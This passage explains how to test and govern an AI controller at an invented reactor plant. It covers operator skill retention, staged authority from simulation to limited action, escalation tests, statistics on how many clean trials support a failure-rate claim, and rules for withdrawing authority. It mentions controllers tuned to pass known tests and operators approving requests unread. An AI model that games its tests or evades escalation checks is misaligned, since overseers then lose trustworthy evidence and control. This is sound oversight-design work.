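Operators' thinking skills may fade before their manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while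 the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

Sixteen pilots are a small sample, but research on skill loss in other fields has found a similar pattern. People lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and mental skills decline more than physical ones. Plant operators should therefore practice predicting how the reactor will respond and noticing when a sensor is wrong, which are both harder than moving a valve.

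Operators stay familiar with how the plant responds if they regularly run it by hand on quiet days. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. If each of a plant's five crews runs the reactor by hand for an hour a week, the AI controller is off for 5 of 168 hours. Even if the plant loses all of the AI's benefit during those hours, it gives up only about 3% of its savings.

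Operators need a simulator to practise diagnosing faults, because they don't get that practice on quiet days. Exercises should start in the middle of a problem, with the automation already compensating for it, because that is how operators will encounter a real one. Operators should also have to work out what has failed, because if they know beforehand that it is a blocked cooler, they practise only the response.

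No experiment has established how often a plant operator needs to practise manual control to stay competent with an AI controller. The rules for American nuclear operators offer a starting point. To keep a licence active, an operator has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. But a shift spent watching a well-automated plant counts as much as one spent running it by hand, so the number of shifts alone is a poor measure of manual skill.

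A plant with an AI controller could count each operator's hours of manual control. An operator who had not run the reactor by hand in the past three months could still stop it at any time, but would need a colleague with recent practice to accept a handover.

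## Testing the arrangement and widening or withdrawing authority

Operators can practise taking over, but the owner also has to find out whether the AI controller will alert an operator when it needs help. Emergencies are too rare at most plants for the owner to learn this from experience. Engineers therefore test the controller in stages, starting on a simulated plant, and widen its authority as it passes each stage.

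### From simulation to action

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path for learned controllers, from simulation through silent running to a limited release. Full release follows only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the way back to the old controller. For the invented plant, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the controller does | What the stage can't test |
|---|---|---|
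| Simulation with injected faults | Runs a model of the plant | Faults that nobody has modelled |
| Silent running | Reads live data and logs what it would do | The effects of its own actions |
| Advice | Proposes changes for the operator to approve | How it performs without review |
| Action within limits | Makes small changes alone | Rare faults that don't happen to occur |

CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems, before moving to the live plant. The more realistic systems can include hardware-in-the-loop setups, where real control equipment runs against a simulated process.

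A simulation also needs realistic delays and workload. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which covers automated cyber defence for plants, recommends adding false alarms and late data, because a system trained without them learns the wrong behaviour. If temperature readings from the invented reactor arrive two minutes late during the partial cooling fault, the temperature the controller receives is 1.5 K too low.

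In silent running, the existing controls keep running the plant. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses a similar test on past data, in which a controller gives advice at each step of a recorded production batch. The plant states are real, but they result from decisions the controller didn't make. If the controller proposes cutting the feed by 2 points and nobody does, its next proposal responds to a reactor that never received the first cut, so the log can't be used to tell whether a series of cuts would have gone too far. Few faults occur during silent running, too. A plant that averages one cooling fault a year has a 78% chance of going three months without one.

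At the advice stage, engineers can learn facts the controller lacked, such as when an operator rejects a feed cut because a fitter is about to restart the pump. But a good record under review doesn't show how the controller would perform alone. If an operator quietly reopens a valve before approving a proposal, the log records a success for the controller. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which deals with software agents, treats the failure rates with and without review as separate and finds no way to derive one from the other using the approval record.

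When the controller first acts alone, it could be limited to a total of 2 points of feed instead of 10, and to day shifts, when engineers are on site.

### The North Sea drilling trial

A drilling trial off Norway went through the last three stages. *North Sea pilot shows potential for interoperability between different automation systems* (Whitfield, 2025) describes an "orchestrator" from the oilfield services company Halliburton that combines advice from several automation systems into one set of targets for pump flow, rotation speed, weight on the drill bit and drilling speed. The advice can conflict, for example when one system recommends slower rotation to reduce vibration while another is designed to drill faster.

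The companies tested it on two wells completed in July 2024, during the 8½-inch and 6-inch sections of each:

- In the silent phase, the driller didn't know what the orchestrator recommended, and the team checked whether its recommendations were stable and relevant.
- In the advisory phase, the driller had to approve every change.
- In the active phase, the targets went straight to the rig's control system, and the driller could take back control at any time.

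The main reported result is that the systems exchanged data consistently throughout each section. This supports the companies' claim that equipment from different suppliers can work together. Whitfield reports no failures, but gives no response times or counts of rejected advice, takeovers or needless warnings. Remote operators verified each decision the system made, so even the active phase doesn't show how the system would perform without review.

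*New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*, in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, identifies Equinor as the operator. It reports that the biggest obstacle is commercial, because existing service contracts and rig day rates fit automation poorly.

The suppliers' own accounts add little about safety. Halliburton (2025) announced the "world's first automated on-bottom drilling system" after delivering a well for Equinor. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes consistent and predictable drilling but gives no figures for escalations or failures. Welmer is chief technology officer of Sekal, one of the partners. He dates the campaign to 2025, so he may also be describing later work.

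JPT also covers a rival system from SLB, which reportedly drilled 48% faster than the manual average with far fewer interventions. Fewer interventions could mean that a system needs less help or that the crew has stopped noticing its mistakes, and only tests with known faults can show which.

### Tests for escalation

The example plant could use these eight tests, with pass marks that the owner sets beforehand:

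| Test | What engineers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalation | Inject a fault that needs a 25-point cut when the limit is 10 | Controller asks for the other 15 within two minutes |
| Needless escalation | Replay a year of ordinary plant data | No more than one false escalation a month |
| Slow response | Send the same request on quiet and busy shifts | At least 95% of answers arrive in time |
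| Unanswered message | Leave the screen unattended | System calls the supervisor after two minutes, and the fallback starts on time |
| Lost communication | Cut the link two minutes into a feed cut | Conventional control completes the cut to 70% |
| Wrong sensor | Make the temperature reading drift upwards | Cuts stop at 10 points and the controller asks |
| Two emergencies | Add a fault in the downstream unit to a cooling fault | Two separate messages, the more urgent one first |
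| Wrong recommendation | Propose full feed while the cooling pump is still weak | Operator refuses |

Average response times can hide failures. In the partial cooling fault, suppose the controller waits for approval before cutting the feed. If its request appears after two minutes, the operator has 14 minutes to answer if the temperature is to stay at least 1 K below the trip. In 20 exercises, 17 answers take 9 minutes on average, two take 15 and 18 minutes, and one never comes:

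Average of the 19 answers = (17 × 9 + 15 + 18) ÷ 19 = 9.8 minutes

Requests without an answer in time = 3 of 20, or 15%

The average response time looks acceptable partly because it leaves out requests that operators never answered, which are the worst result. The plant should count unanswered requests as late and report the share of all requests that miss the deadline.

The lost-communication test can reveal a rule that works only in normal operation. For example, a rule to hold the last setpoints when the link fails would leave a feed cut half finished, as the freeze button does.

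Tests should pay particular attention to bad sensor data. In Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, the researcher Rodica Mihai warns that such data can become harder to detect as decisions move to automated systems. Engineers should score the controller's diagnosis separately from its action, as recommended in *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models. A controller might correctly identify a faulty sensor and still propose an unnecessary feed cut.

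The test of whether operators reject wrong recommendations should take place on a simulator. Operators should know that some recommendations in the exercises will be wrong, but not which ones. Most should be right, because operators who expect every recommendation to be wrong could pass by rejecting them all.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the controller fails to escalate in a fraction *p* of emergencies. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is:

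Chance of a clean record = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and 299 trials, the chance of passing every trial is 4.95%. A controller that fails 1% of the time or more would pass all 299 less than 1 time in 20, which is what it means to claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With 298 trials, the chance is just above 5%.

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate they can rule out, at 95% confidence |
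|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 29 | Above 10% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

The North Sea trial covered only four well sections, so even if the orchestrator escalated correctly in all of them, it could still fail in half of future sections. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* rejects "ten clean approvals" as a basis for letting an agent act unattended.

For small failure rates, three divided by the rate gives almost the same number of trials. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the general form of this rule to self-driving cars. It estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, so matching them with 95% confidence would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. Trials can't establish rates that low on their own, which is a good reason to keep the independent trip,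 but they can support a modest claim, such as the 1 failure in 10 that designers may assume for ordinary control.

One failure in the series raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. If engineers fix the mistake, they need to test the new version in a new series. They should set its length in advance, because any controller can produce a long enough clean run if people keep restarting the count. An agent that fails 10% of the time takes 202 approvals on average to reach 29 clean ones in a row.

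Developers may also tune a controller until it passes a known test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. The owner should therefore keep some of the test faults secret from the developers.

A low failure rate can still add up to many failures. At 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

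### Why repeating one fault is not enough

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent samples of the emergencies the plant will face. Running the same cooling fault 299 times samples only one of those emergencies.

Suppose the plant has ten equally common kinds of emergency, and the controller handles nine but always misses a stuck flow sensor. It fails in 10% of emergencies, yet it passes all 299 runs of a pump failure. If engineers draw 29 emergencies at random instead, the chance of never drawing the stuck sensor is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

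Repeated runs of the same fault are still useful for measuring a language model's consistency, because it may answer the same question differently each time. If engineers pick ten faults from a much larger set and run each one 30 times, the 300 results may be little better than ten trials as evidence about the other faults. The experiment with language-model agents described earlier has the same limitation, because it ran each model ten times on each of only eight faults.

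*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a method that allows for related tests and combines their results with prior assumptions about the software. But no calculation can add a kind of fault that the tests left out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats the probability of failure and the coverage of possible disturbances as separate measures. In the invented plant, engineers could vary the size and speed of the cooling loss, the starting feed, the sensor errors and the operator's other work.

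It also helps to include deliberately difficult cases. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming book, calculates that if 1% of runs fail, it takes 458 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure. If a harder test raises the failure rate to 30%, it takes only 13. Difficult cases find mistakes faster, but they exaggerate how often the controller would fail in ordinary use, so the plant also needs a random sample.

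### A good trigger that is usually wrong

CISA advises owners to compare a system's false positives with how often real events occur. Suppose a trigger for cooling faults catches 99% of them and fires wrongly in only 2% of ordinary shifts. With two shifts a day and one fault a year, ten years look like this:

| | Number of shifts | Trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fault | 10 | About 10 |
| No cooling fault | 7,290 | 146 |

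Only 10 of the 156 escalations, or 6%, are real. On a simulator with 100 faults and 100 ordinary shifts, the same trigger would give 99 real escalations and 2 false ones, so 98% would be real. Operators trained on that simulator would expect escalations to be real much more often than they are in operation.

Requiring a second measurement might reduce false escalations to 0.1% of shifts, but the system might then catch only 90% of faults. Over ten years, the plant would get nine real escalations and about seven false ones, and would miss one fault. That could be a reasonable trade-off here because the trip still protects the reactor, but it would be a poor one for a fault that the trip can't detect.

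Proving such a low false rate by silent running would take 2,995 clean shifts, or more than four years. Engineers can replay old plant records instead, as long as the equipment hasn't changed much since. Neighbouring shifts often share weather and a production plan, so the records should cover different seasons and operating conditions.

### When to narrow or withdraw authority

A controller earns its authority with a particular model on particular equipment. ADMITBench makes its own verdicts equally narrow, with each pass covering one proposed action under one version of the plant's description. The owner should decide beforehand which changes end that authority:

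| Sign | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any new version | Repeat the simulated tests, then run silently |
| Changed equipment | New cooler, pump or sensor | Ask first until engineers have recalculated the limits |
| Drift | Average prediction error doubles in a month | Halve the limits and look for the cause |
| Rising overrides | 8 of the last 50 proposals, up from 2 | Return to the advice stage |
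| Approvals too fast to have been read | More than 1 in 10 given within five seconds | Supervisor must also approve feed increases |

For model updates, Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded faults and accepting the new version only if the validator approves its actions. Similar wording doesn't show that two versions will act alike, since a model can describe a cut in the same words and choose a different size. Vyas and colleagues expect updates to break the output format more often than they worsen the reasoning, and they expect format errors to be easier to detect. Repeating 299 trials of 20 minutes each takes about 100 hours in real time, or about ten hours on ten copies of the simulator.

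Operators may still reject an update that passes these tests. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) reports that operators reject 23% of the policies that pass accuracy tests, unless the release process also scores operator trust. The figure comes from the system's developers, but it is a reason to put major updates through the advice stage again.

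Drift means that a model becomes less accurate as conditions in the plant diverge from those in its training data. A dirtier cooler or a new raw material can cause drift even if nobody changes the software.

If the true override rate were still 2 in 50, eight or more overrides in 50 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Such a rise may mean that the controller has become worse or that the downstream unit has become more sensitive to feed cuts. A very low rate isn't necessarily good, because operators may have stopped checking.

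Approval times help show whether operators read requests before approving them. The decision summary for the reactor takes about 20 seconds to read, so an operator who approves it within five seconds probably hasn't read it, though they may already have been watching the same instruments. Reducing needless requests is more likely to help than disabling the approval button for 20 seconds, which would make operators wait but wouldn't make them read the summary.

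The AI's limits should narrow automatically, but not halfway through an emergency. If the limit fell from 40 points to 10 during a cooling fault, the feed cut could stop too early and let the reactor trip. Conventional control should finish the cut before the limit narrows. Restoring the wider limits then requires approval from the safety engineer and the plant manager, as any widening does.

### Reviewing an event from the log

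Take the unconfirmed cooling fault from the decision summary, where the controller needed an answer by 14:28. Suppose the reactor tripped, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Temperature starts to rise, cooling-water flow reads normal |
| 14:01 | Request to cut the feed to 70% appears on the screen |
| 14:02 | Operator presses "seen" |
| 14:04 to 14:29 | Operator handles 43 alarms from the downstream unit |
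| 14:05 | Feed reaches 90%, the ordinary limit |
| 14:31 | Operator approves the request |
| 14:32 | Reactor trips |

The full log shows a gap in the design that can't be seen in the last two lines, which on their own make a slow operator look like the cause. The system calls the supervisor if nobody presses "seen" within two minutes, but it has no rule for a request that someone has seen and not answered. If it had called the supervisor at 14:13 and the further cut had started at 14:15, the temperature would have peaked about 8.2 K above normal.

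Reviewers can reconstruct this only if the log includes the controller's proposals, the alarms, and the message as it appeared on the screen. The systems' clocks also need to be synchronized. If the alarm system's clock were half an hour slow, the 43 alarms would seem to have come before the request, and the operator would appear to have been free to deal with it.

The log doesn't record why the operator dealt with the downstream unit first, so the reviewers have to ask the operator. They should also find out why the flow sensor read normal, since a correct reading would have confirmed the fault and let the controller make the whole cut itself. Engineers can then replay the event on the simulator with the new rule and add the event to the tests that every later version has to pass.
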